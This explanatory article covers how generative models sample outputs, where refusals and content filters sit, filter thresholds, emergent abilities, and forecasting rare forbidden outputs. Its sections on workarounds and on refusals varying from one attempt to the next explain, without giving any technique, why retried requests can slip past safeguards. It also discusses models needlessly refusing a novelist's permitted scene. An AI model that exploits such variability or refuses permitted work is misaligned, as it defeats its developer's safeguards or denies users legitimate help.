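# Unpredictable outputs of generative models and user workarounds to content filters

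## What is a generative model, and what is a content filter?

A generative model is a computer system that learns from large amounts of data and then produces new text, images, video or sound in response to a request. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. People can ask for anything they can put into words, so no company can check every possible answer in advance, and most companies add content filters. A content filter checks requests or outputs and blocks what the company's rules forbid. It is separate from the model, although users can easily confuse the two because they see both on the same screen.

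### How a model produces an answer

A text model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. The model uses the text so far to score every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these random choices, and each one affects the probabilities for the next, so two answers to the same request can diverge at the third word and end up with little in common.

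Temperature is a setting that developers can raise to make unlikely tokens more probable or lower to make them less probable. If s(i) is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is exp(s(i)/T) divided by the sum of exp(s(j)/T) over all tokens j. Suppose a story has reached the words "the detective opened the door and found a", and only three tokens are at all likely to come next: "body" with a score of 2, "letter" with 1 and "cat" with 0. At a temperature of 1, "body" has a probability of about 67% and "cat" about 9%. At 0.5 the figures are 87% and under 2%. At 2 they are 51% and 19%, so nearly one story in five would include a cat that the user didn't request.

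Many image models work by diffusion. In training, the developer adds random noise to pictures and the network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, a grid of random numbers, and the network removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, guided by the user's words. A different starting grid gives a different picture. OpenAI's DALL·E is a diffusion model. The image generator that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in March 2025 is autoregressive (OpenAI, 2025), meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, much as a text model builds a sentence, and its output also depends on chance.

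### Where a restriction can sit

A company can restrict a model at six points, two of them before users have access to it. Two requests to a general chatbot illustrate what the restrictions at each point do. In one, a novelist asks for a scene in which a detective finds a man dead from poison. In the other, someone asks for a practical method of poisoning a relative.

Developers start with the training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for an image generator, describes filtering that reduces personal information and classifiers that help keep out explicit material. But data selection does little to separate the two poison requests. Crime novels, pharmacology textbooks and court reports all discuss poisons, and a model trained on none of them would serve the novelist and a worried parent poorly.

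Developers then train the model further, with examples and ratings, until it tends to decline certain requests. A response in which the model itself declines is called a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains its models to refuse requests for help that would make violence materially easier, and to keep answering factual, historical and educational questions while leaving out operational detail. The novelist should therefore get the scene, perhaps with the poison described vaguely, and the other user should get a refusal. But the model generates refusals by the same sampling as any other answer, so training can make a refusal very probable but not certain.

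Companies also place written instructions before the conversation, usually where the user can't see them. A firm that runs a homework helper for ten-year-olds could instruct the model to keep killings out of its stories, which would also rule out the novelist's scene. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists a training method called the "instruction hierarchy", which teaches a model to put the company's instructions above the user's when they conflict. A company can rewrite an instruction quickly and without new training, but the instruction still works only if the model follows it.

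A filter on the request runs before the model answers. With Images 2.5, OpenAI first has a language model compare the request with the company's policies, and a separate monitor then checks all the text and pictures that go into the generator. A good filter passes the novelist's request and blocks the other one, but a crude one may block both because both mention poison and death.

If the request passes, a filter can still check the output. This second check is useful because an innocent request sometimes leads to a forbidden output, and a forbidden request may look innocent. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2*, the company runs frames and audio transcripts from its video generator through safety models. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, was an early filtered product. Its *How does content moderation work?* explains that the software generates several continuations at once, so that if one fails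 the filter, the player gets another. The player might never learn that the filter had discarded one.

Output filtering is awkward for chatbots that display text as the model produces it. Anthropic runs classifiers on the text as it streams and ends the stream when they detect a likely violation. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, the company's moderation tool for outside developers returns its scores only once the full output exists. A developer who uses it therefore has to make users wait or show them unchecked text.

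The sixth restriction applies to the account. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk thresholds gets errors and a warning email. It loses access to the model if such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. For a single suspicious user, OpenAI may delay an answer while it runs extra checks, or block that user's identifier. Staff also review flagged conversations in context, and users can appeal, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. The person who asked for a poisoning method can therefore lose an account even if the model never gave them the method. By contrast, AI Dungeon issues no flags, suspensions or bans for private single-player games.

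Other documentation describes similar layering. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes combining trained refusals in the GPT-6 Astra model with system-level classifiers and later detection of misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* covers policy, training, testing, real-time enforcement and the search for new kinds of misuse. Such layering is less common when a company releases a model for others to run. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed models served over the internet come with some built-in protection, such as input and output filters, while developers who build on open models often have to assemble their own.

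A refusal comes from the model, while a block comes from a separate filter. Repeating a request produces a new sample, so the model may answer what it refused before or refuse what it answered. A filter on the request will usually give an identical request the same score each time. Companies don't always use the terms this way. OpenAI uses "upstream refusals" for checks that stop a request before it reaches the image model, which makes them blocks. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* also uses "refusal" for cases in which a classifier cut the answer off.

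OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and the results show how much each layer contributed. The main version of the model produced safe images for 77.0% of the prompts, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have given the user a forbidden image. The split varied widely by subject. Political prompts mostly led to safe images (90.4%, with 9.2% blocked), while sexual prompts were mostly blocked (89.1%, with 10.4% leading to safe images). OpenAI ran these tests itself, and its automated grading may contain errors. Because the prompts were deliberately hard, the 1.09% does not estimate how often ordinary users encounter a forbidden image.

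### Three kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a word list, which blocks any text containing a listed term. Word lists are still in use. OpenAI includes blocklists among its detection methods, and *Moderation at the Crossroads*, from the UChicago Data Science Institute, features a study whose researchers want generative platforms to be more open about their lists of banned terms. A list that includes "poison" blocks a novelist who uses the word but allows a request that describes a poisoning in other words.

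Another kind of filter compares a request's meaning with that of known forbidden requests. A model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The developer stores the embeddings of the forbidden requests. The software then measures how closely a new request's embedding points in the same direction as each stored one, and blocks the request if the closest match exceeds a set limit. This can catch a paraphrase that shares no words with the original, but it also tends to block a history question whose embedding is close to that of a forbidden request.

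Hash matching finds copies of known files by computing a file's fingerprint and comparing it with theirs. OpenAI uses it to find known child sexual abuse material, partly through a library from the child-safety organisation Thorn, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. A newly generated picture has no entry in such a library, so the company needs other methods to detect it.

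The third kind is a trained classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely a text or picture is to belong to a forbidden category. OpenAI's moderation classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. In one example from OpenAI, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the classifier flags it only for violence. Flagged content is not necessarily blocked, and OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies. This is sensible advice because the classifier can flag even a refusal that discusses the harmful thing it declines to provide.

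### Moving the threshold

A filter blocks content that scores above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI moderation guardrail* describes a tool that uses a threshold of 0.5 by default and lets developers lower it to block borderline content. At 0.3, the war-film frame would also count as graphic violence.

Two kinds of error follow. A false positive is a permitted request or output that the filter blocks, such as the novelist's scene. A false negative is a forbidden one that the filter lets through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter handles 10,000 requests of which 100 break the rules:

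| Threshold | Forbidden requests blocked | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 800 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 stops seven more forbidden requests but also blocks 600 more permitted ones. Even at 0.5, where the filter wrongly blocks only about 2% of permitted requests, more than two thirds of the requests it blocks are permitted, because permitted requests far outnumber forbidden ones.

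Developers often measure a classifier across all thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are forbidden, and recall is the share of forbidden items that the classifier flags. Plotting precision against recall at each threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect classifier. For text, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an area of 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. The gap is only a rough guide because the area also depends on how common each category is in the test data, but a developer filtering threats should expect a worse trade-off between precision and recall than one filtering sexual content.

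Adding a layer can have the same effect as lowering a threshold. When OpenAI added the chat model's refusals to the other safeguards on its GPT-4o image generator, the generator's score for avoiding unsafe output rose from 0.955 to 0.971, but its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.941 to 0.856. A better model can reduce both unsafe output and needless refusals, which moving the threshold of an existing classifier cannot do. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* claims that Astra improves on its predecessor in both respects.

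### Static filters, adaptive safeguards and workarounds

A static filter is a content filter whose rules or trained parameters stay fixed after release until someone replaces them. Most filters in use are probably static. One example is the OpenAI classifier with the areas of 0.950 and 0.637. It dates from 26 September 2024, and OpenAI was still documenting it in June 2026. Its test results cover only datasets available at its release. Developers can fix their software to that version to keep results reproducible, or they can use the newest version, though OpenAI warns that thresholds may need adjusting after an upgrade.

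An adaptive safeguard is one that its developer regularly updates based on what users do. A classifier that the developer replaces with a larger one every year, without looking at how people use the product, would not be an adaptive safeguard.

A workaround is any way a user gets output that a company's restriction was meant to prevent. Many researchers and companies call it a jailbreak. The definition applies regardless of motive, so it covers both a bored teenager and a poisoner. It does not cover a novelist who rewords a wrongly blocked scene until it passes, because the rules already allowed that scene. However, the novelist and the poisoner can look much alike in the company's logs, since both have a blocked request followed by a reworded one.

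## Why can developers not say in advance what a model will produce?

Before training a large language model, a developer can estimate fairly accurately how well it will predict text on average, but can't tell from that estimate which skills the model will have or how it will answer a particular request. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) described this contrast, and researchers have since argued about how sharp it is. Some uncertainty remains after training, because a model can give different answers to the same request.

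### Smooth loss and uneven abilities

This average is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 50% and about 0.11 if it was 90%. Developers average these values over a very large body of text.

The average loss falls along a regular curve, called a scaling law, as developers add training data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Ganguli and colleagues compare these three inputs to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, since a shortage of any one limits what the others can do. On logarithmic axes the curve is close to a straight line over several orders of magnitude, so a company can train a few small models, extend the line and estimate the loss of a model that would cost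 far more. Ganguli and colleagues think this predictability makes large investments less risky, and so helps explain why companies keep building bigger models.

Specific skills can improve abruptly as models get larger. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, came in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

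A smooth average can hide such jumps because each skill affects only a tiny part of the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token in a million is part of the answer to an addition problem, and that a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens from 2 to 0. The average loss falls by 0.000002, too little to notice, even though the larger model adds perfectly where the smaller one guessed. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

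Ganguli and colleagues make two further claims that don't depend on sudden jumps. The first is that developers can't foresee every use. AI Dungeon's developers, for example, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy games, and players found that they could get it to discuss anything. To illustrate this, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would re-offend, a use they oppose. Their data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, an algorithm that produces risk scores for defendants. Like COMPAS, it wrongly predicted re-offending much more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A developer who tested the model only on its expected uses would have missed both the ability and the bias.

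The other claim is that outputs are hard to predict even when the request is fixed. Ganguli and colleagues asked an AI assistant to tell them something offensive. It listed offences by other AI systems and got some of the details wrong. A developer would probably have expected that request to produce insults, and a filter for insults would have let the false details through.

### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

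Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named these jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They catalogued 137 examples.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens. If the researcher gives credit only for a perfect answer, and errors are independent, the expected score is p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90% produces scores of 0.2%, 3%, 17% and 59%. On a graph the ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model's accuracy per token rose by the same amount at each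 step.

The same arithmetic makes the jump in GPT-3's addition scores look much more gradual. If every sum had four digits and the model chose each digit separately, scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% would mean getting under 32%, 53% and 95% of individual digits right. This is a simplification, since the model's tokens don't match digits exactly and its errors aren't independent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong tokens instead of using all-or-nothing scoring, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the small models scored above chance, at rates too low for the earlier, shorter tests to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, they found that two all-or-nothing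 measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

They did not claim that emergent abilities never occur, only that researchers had created some of the published cases by their choice of measure.

Critics have questioned whether measures that give partial credit capture the right thing. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, but it is off by 7,000. They also point out that some tasks in Wei and colleagues' catalogue, such as French-to-English translation, showed sharp jumps even with partial credit. The criticism about digits seems right for anyone who needs a correct sum, but the main use of partial credit is prediction,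 and a developer who had tracked how many digits GPT-3 got right could have seen the ability coming.

Other researchers looked for jumps that no change of measure would remove. According to Berti and colleagues, Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and scored them on two exams by the probability they gave to the right option. The jumps remained, and they came when the training loss fell below a certain value, largely regardless of the model's size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the definition that Du and colleagues then proposed, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Developers can forecast loss, but to predict an ability they also need to know its critical value, and so far the way to find that value is to train a model that passes it. Berti and colleagues also cite work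 by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed widely in their abilities after a change in the data.

Another explanation is luck in training. A number called the seed determines the random parameters a model starts with and, usually, the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add long numbers, using hundreds of seeds. At many sizes, the models split into one group that could add numbers longer than those in training and another that mostly failed. The probability of landing in the successful group rose gradually with model size. But researchers usually train only one model of each size, so their graph shows a jump wherever models of neighboring sizes land in different groups.

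Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model. They took a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, one group of models scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while the other scored at least as well as guessing. All the retrained models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around the guessing level or above. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers measured loss instead of right and wrong answers, so the scoring method alone doesn't explain the split. However, the experiment retrained only part of a small model rather than repeating a full training run, and nobody knows how far the result applies to the largest models, which are too expensive to train 80 times.

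More recent evidence is mixed. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transitions among 1,186 models on six tests or 4,569 models on six harder ones. However, pooling models with different designs could blur jumps that happen at different sizes, so individual families may still change suddenly. Gu and colleagues, also cited by Berti and colleagues, mixed invented biographies into web text and found sharp transitions in what models memorised, even when they measured it by loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes under several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

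Both camps are probably right about some cases. The choice of scoring method produced many of the early examples, but a smaller number of jumps still appear under every scoring method researchers have tried. For a company about to train a model, it matters more whether anyone can forecast a skill before it appears, and researchers have tested that directly.

### Forecasting a test score before training

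*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related performance to loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Details of the set-up also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, only one of two research groups found a clean trend. Both had trained their models on the same kind of web text, but they used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer choices.

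Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They ran 130 experiments and related accuracy directly to computing power with the formula −log(Q) = A/C^α, where Q is the accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are numbers fitted separately for each test. They then forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The average error over twelve tests was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K.

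The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. For these forecasts, Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of training text to parameters fixed. They fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so their method applies once an ability has begun to show. Lourie and colleagues used other people's data and included tasks on which small models show nothing useful. It is harder for a company to forecast an ability that its small models don't yet have.

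van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get some information out of models that score near zero. They make each problem easier by a controlled amount. In one version, they put part of a worked solution in front of the model. In another, they show the whole solution with some of the words hidden, and in a third they let a stronger model influence each choice of token. Small models then succeed some of the time, and their accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. In its simplest form, the forecast is

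accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aC + bH + c)))

where C is the logarithm of computing power, H is the amount of help, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for a larger model without help.

They tried this on the Delphi family of models, the largest of which used a thousand times more computing power than any model used to make the forecast. It solved 25.9% of the GSM8K problems. An ordinary scaling law predicted a score 13 points too low, while the forecast made with help from a stronger model came within 3 points. The new method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families and three mathematical and expert-level tests.

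Another approach is to train a neural network to do the forecasting. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that one such network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula. The network's inputs include the model's accuracy earlier in training, so it requires some results from the model before it can forecast later ones.

Forecasting has clearly improved, and the claim that new abilities are generally unpredictable is out of date. But each of these methods needs a test with known answers, and the method of van Adrichem and colleagues usually needs worked solutions too. None can forecast a use that nobody has thought to test. The model also changes after the stage that most scaling laws describe. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training, such as teaching a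 model to follow instructions, can shift performance substantially, so models that used similar amounts of computing power can differ widely. Developers usually teach refusals in this later training, so refusals are especially hard to forecast from small models.

### Why a finished model's answers vary

After training, a model's parameters stay the same until the company changes them. Users still get different answers to what looks like the same request, for four main reasons.

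**Sampling.** The temperature formula also works directly on probabilities: raise each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. Take three candidate tokens with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at a temperature of 1:

| Temperature | Likeliest token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
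| 2 | 70% | 22% | 7% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the calculation squares each probability, so the third token becomes about eighty times less likely. At a temperature of 2, it takes their square roots, and the same token becomes about seven times more likely.

Even a small chance of picking a less likely token at each step adds up over a long answer. If a model picks the most likely token 99% of the time at each of 200 steps, the chance that it does so at every step is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and an average answer contains two less likely tokens. If the figure at each step were 90%, the model would pick the most likely token throughout less than once in a billion attempts. Many of these departures hardly matter, such as "large" in place of "big", but a different name in the second paragraph of a detective story can change who the murderer is.

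Researchers have to allow for this variation when they test models. To measure accuracy, van Adrichem and colleagues collected ten answers to each problem on two of their tests and at least 32 from each model on GSM8K. They also found that they could rank two nearly equal models as accurately with one answer per problem, if they supplied part of the solution, as with five answers without help. A company that reads only one answer to each test request therefore learns little about what users will see.

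**Rounding and parallel computation.** Developers can remove the deliberate randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software choose the highest-scoring token at every step. The same text may still produce different answers. Georgii, Nakajima and colleagues trace the problem in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* to how computers round numbers and the order in which parallel hardware performs calculations.

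A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of operations for each token, and the chips divide them among many units working at once. The order can change from one run to the next, and it can also depend on how many other users' requests the server is processing.

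The resulting differences are tiny, and usually the same token still has the highest score. But when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one scores highest. The model then continues from a different text, and the answers can diverge further. Georgii and colleagues describe this as chaotic amplification of numerical noise. They also suggest that this unrepeatability might be a basis for genuinely novel behaviour. That is much more speculative, because a change caused by rounding errors gives no reason to expect the new answer to be more original than the old one.

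A classifier used as a filter is subject to the same errors. They change its decision only when a score is almost exactly at the threshold, so few users will ever see a filter give different results for the same text for this reason.

**Wording and context.** Any change to a model's input text can change its answer. In the experiment on criminal defendants, Ganguli and colleagues gave the model descriptions with and without the defendant's race. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but the largest model's rate of wrongly predicting re-offending was 1.5 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones when the descriptions omitted race, and 2.21 times as high when they included it. A tester who measured only accuracy would have missed this change.

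Examples in the request can have larger effects. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Lu and colleagues in which models from four families did little better than guessing on all but two of 22 tasks when the request contained no worked examples. Those models are now old, and current ones need much less help. Van Adrichem and colleagues show that context can still matter a lot for small models. Without help, Delphi models scored close to zero on GSM8K until they had used about 10^22 operations in training. When the researchers supplied a worked solution with half its words hidden, models trained with about a thousandth as many operations scored above 7%. Adding a partial solution changes a request much more than rewording the question does, so this result is better evidence of what context can bring out of a model than of how sensitive the model is to small changes such as a comma.

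Users cannot see much of the context a chatbot receives. When two people type the same sentence, the model may receive it with different earlier messages, stored preferences or company instructions. The full inputs then differ, so there is no reason to expect the same answer. A company that tests the sentence by itself has tested only one of the many contexts in which users will send it.

A company can replace a model, train it further, rewrite its hidden instructions or adjust a filter while the product keeps the same name. If the company doesn't announce the change, users can only infer it from different answers, which random sampling could also explain. Some services let outside developers choose a fixed version, as OpenAI does with its moderation classifier, but people using an ordinary chatbot usually can't.

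An update meant to improve one skill can affect others. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang in which models with later training differed significantly from those without it, and mathematical skill and truthfulness sometimes moved in the opposite direction to general reasoning. Work by Zhao and colleagues suggests that, at least for small models, a replacement trained on the same data with the same settings but a different seed could lack a skill that the old model had. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a company that wants to rely on it has to repeat the test after a change.

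### Refusing and answering the same request

The same causes make refusals inconsistent. Suppose a model refuses a particular request with a fixed probability each time, and each attempt starts a new conversation. If r is the probability of a refusal and a user makes n attempts, the chance of seeing at least one refusal and at least one answer is 1 − r^n − (1 − r)^n. For some illustrative values:

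| Chance of refusal each time | Both outcomes in 5 attempts | Both outcomes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 41% | 65% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.8% |

Requests near the edge of a company's rules will produce the most visible inconsistency. Training may push the refusal rate r close to 100% for a clearly forbidden request, and r may be close to zero for a harmless one. A novelist's request for a poisoning scene may fall somewhere between. Two novelists could then send the same request on the same day, and one would get a scene while the other got a refusal. The first might reasonably conclude that the company allows poisoning scenes, and the second that it forbids them.

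Temperature also affects how often a model refuses. The opening words of a reply often determine whether the rest is a refusal. If the model has a 90% chance of starting with a refusal and a 10% chance of starting to answer, the formula used for the three tokens gives a refusal rate of about 99% at a temperature of 0.5 and 75% at a temperature of 2. This calculation oversimplifies by treating the decision as a single choice, but it shows why developers should test refusals at the temperature they intend to release. Testing at a lower temperature would make the model look more consistent than users will find it.

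Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of the variation between responses to the same prompt, but it would not improve the model's decisions. If one early choice determined whether the model refused, a model that refuses a novelist's permitted scene 60% of the time would wrongly refuse it every time, and a model that refuses a forbidden request 40% of the time would never refuse it.

Users also can't easily tell why a reply changed. A user who gets a refusal in the morning and an answer in the afternoon may have seen two samples from the same model. The earlier messages in the conversation may also have been different, the company may have updated the system between the two attempts, or a separate filter may have blocked the first one. One pair of replies isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but repeated trials with the same wording, settings and version can show how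 much the model's replies vary on their own.

### Random, unknown or impossible to forecast

People who call generative models unpredictable may mean that the outputs are random, that nobody knows them until someone runs the model, or that nobody can forecast them even statistically. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Developers largely choose how random a model's outputs are. Most chatbots sample their answers, so their outputs are random in the way that rolls of a loaded die are. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, and engineers can remove the remaining variation by making the hardware do its sums in a fixed order, though this usually slows the model.

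Removing randomness from a model would do little to help its developer know in advance what it might produce. A model calculates each answer using billions of parameters, and in general nobody has a shortcut that gives the result without doing the calculation. The developer can run the model on any chosen request, but users can send more possible requests than anyone could run. The outputs for untested requests would remain unknown even if the model always gave the same answer to the same request.

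Developers who can't predict a model's next answer can often estimate how frequently a certain type of answer will appear, sometimes even when that type is rare. Krajewski and colleagues, for instance, fitted a formula for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a programming problem succeeds, using smaller models and up to 32 attempts. When they tested it on held-out data from larger models and higher numbers of attempts, its average error was 2.8 percentage points, though each individual program was still a matter of chance. Ganguli and colleagues found that rude or disrespectful text became steadily more common as models grew, so a developer could extrapolate the trend even for this unwanted behaviour.

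Such forecasts apply to a specific model, its settings and a specific set of requests. If users send different requests, the rates can change, and the developer may have no earlier figures to extend. Before Ganguli and colleagues asked a language model about defendants in Florida, nobody had an error rate for that task on which to base a forecast.

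## How likely is a rare output once many people use a model?

A model that produces no forbidden output in 1,000 test requests may still produce it in about 0.3% of requests. If every request has the same independent chance p of failure, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above 0.3%. More generally, the upper bound after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. At a rate of 0.3%, a service that handled a billion requests a day would produce three million forbidden outputs daily.

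The chance that an output with probability p appears at least once in n independent requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a one-in-a-million output, this gives:

| Requests | Chance of at least one | Average number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | 1,000 |

A tester would need about three million requests for a 95% chance of seeing this output at least once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day, so users send three million requests very quickly.

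Small tests also rank good models unreliably. A model that is right 99.9% of the time makes 1,000 errors in a million requests, while one that is right 99.999% of the time makes ten. On a test of 1,000 requests, the worse model still has a 37% chance of a perfect score. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models with accuracies above 99.9%.

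A content filter reduces these numbers, but rare failures still add up. Suppose a model produces a forbidden output once in a million requests and the filter misses 1% of such outputs. Users would then see one forbidden output per 100 million requests, or about ten a day on a service that handles a billion requests daily.

### Different requests carry different risks

These calculations use the same probability for every request, but a request for a cake recipe is much less likely to produce a forbidden output than a request for a poison. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each request its own elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows a given behaviour. Because models sample their answers, a request that the model refused in a test may still have an elicitation probability of 1% or just one in a million.

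Jones and colleagues then define two risks for a service that receives n requests. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n answers shows the behaviour:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities.

If a service receives 10,000 requests, and one has an elicitation probability of 50% while the rest have none, the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk are both 50%. If every request instead has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. In the first case, the developer could remove the risk by finding one request and fixing the model's response to it, but in the second there is no particular request to fix. Jones and colleagues also found high aggregate risks in experiments where no single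 request was likely to produce the behaviour.

### How to forecast from a small test

A developer with 1,000 test requests has probably not seen the kind of request that occurs once in 100,000. Jones and colleagues estimate how dangerous that request would be from the most dangerous ones in the test:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test request, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). The score rises with p, but it spreads out very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare.
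2. Take the ten highest scores. Match each one with the share of test requests that scored at least as high. In a test of 1,000 requests, this is 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
3. Plot the logarithm of the share against the score, and fit a straight line through the ten points.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000, read off the score and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast of the worst-query risk for 100,000 requests.

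A simplified example with invented numbers uses only two of the ten points:

| Share of requests | Elicitation probability | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.01% | 10^−4 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% | 10^−3 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% | 10^−2.25 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% | 10^−1.69 |

Between the two measured rows, the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in requests. To forecast the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw many elicitation probabilities at random and put them into the formula. They draw from the measured values for ordinary requests and use the line for the rarest ones.

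The reason for using a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. Its central theorem says that the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three families of distribution, if it settles at all. This holds for a very wide range of distributions of the individual values. One of the three is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that the maximum exceeds x is

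1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ and β set its position and width. When x is large, the inner term exp(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is tiny. The chance is therefore about exp(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x. The same holds for single requests. At very high scores, the chance that the highest of k requests exceeds x is about k times the chance that one request does, and dividing by k moves the line without bending it.

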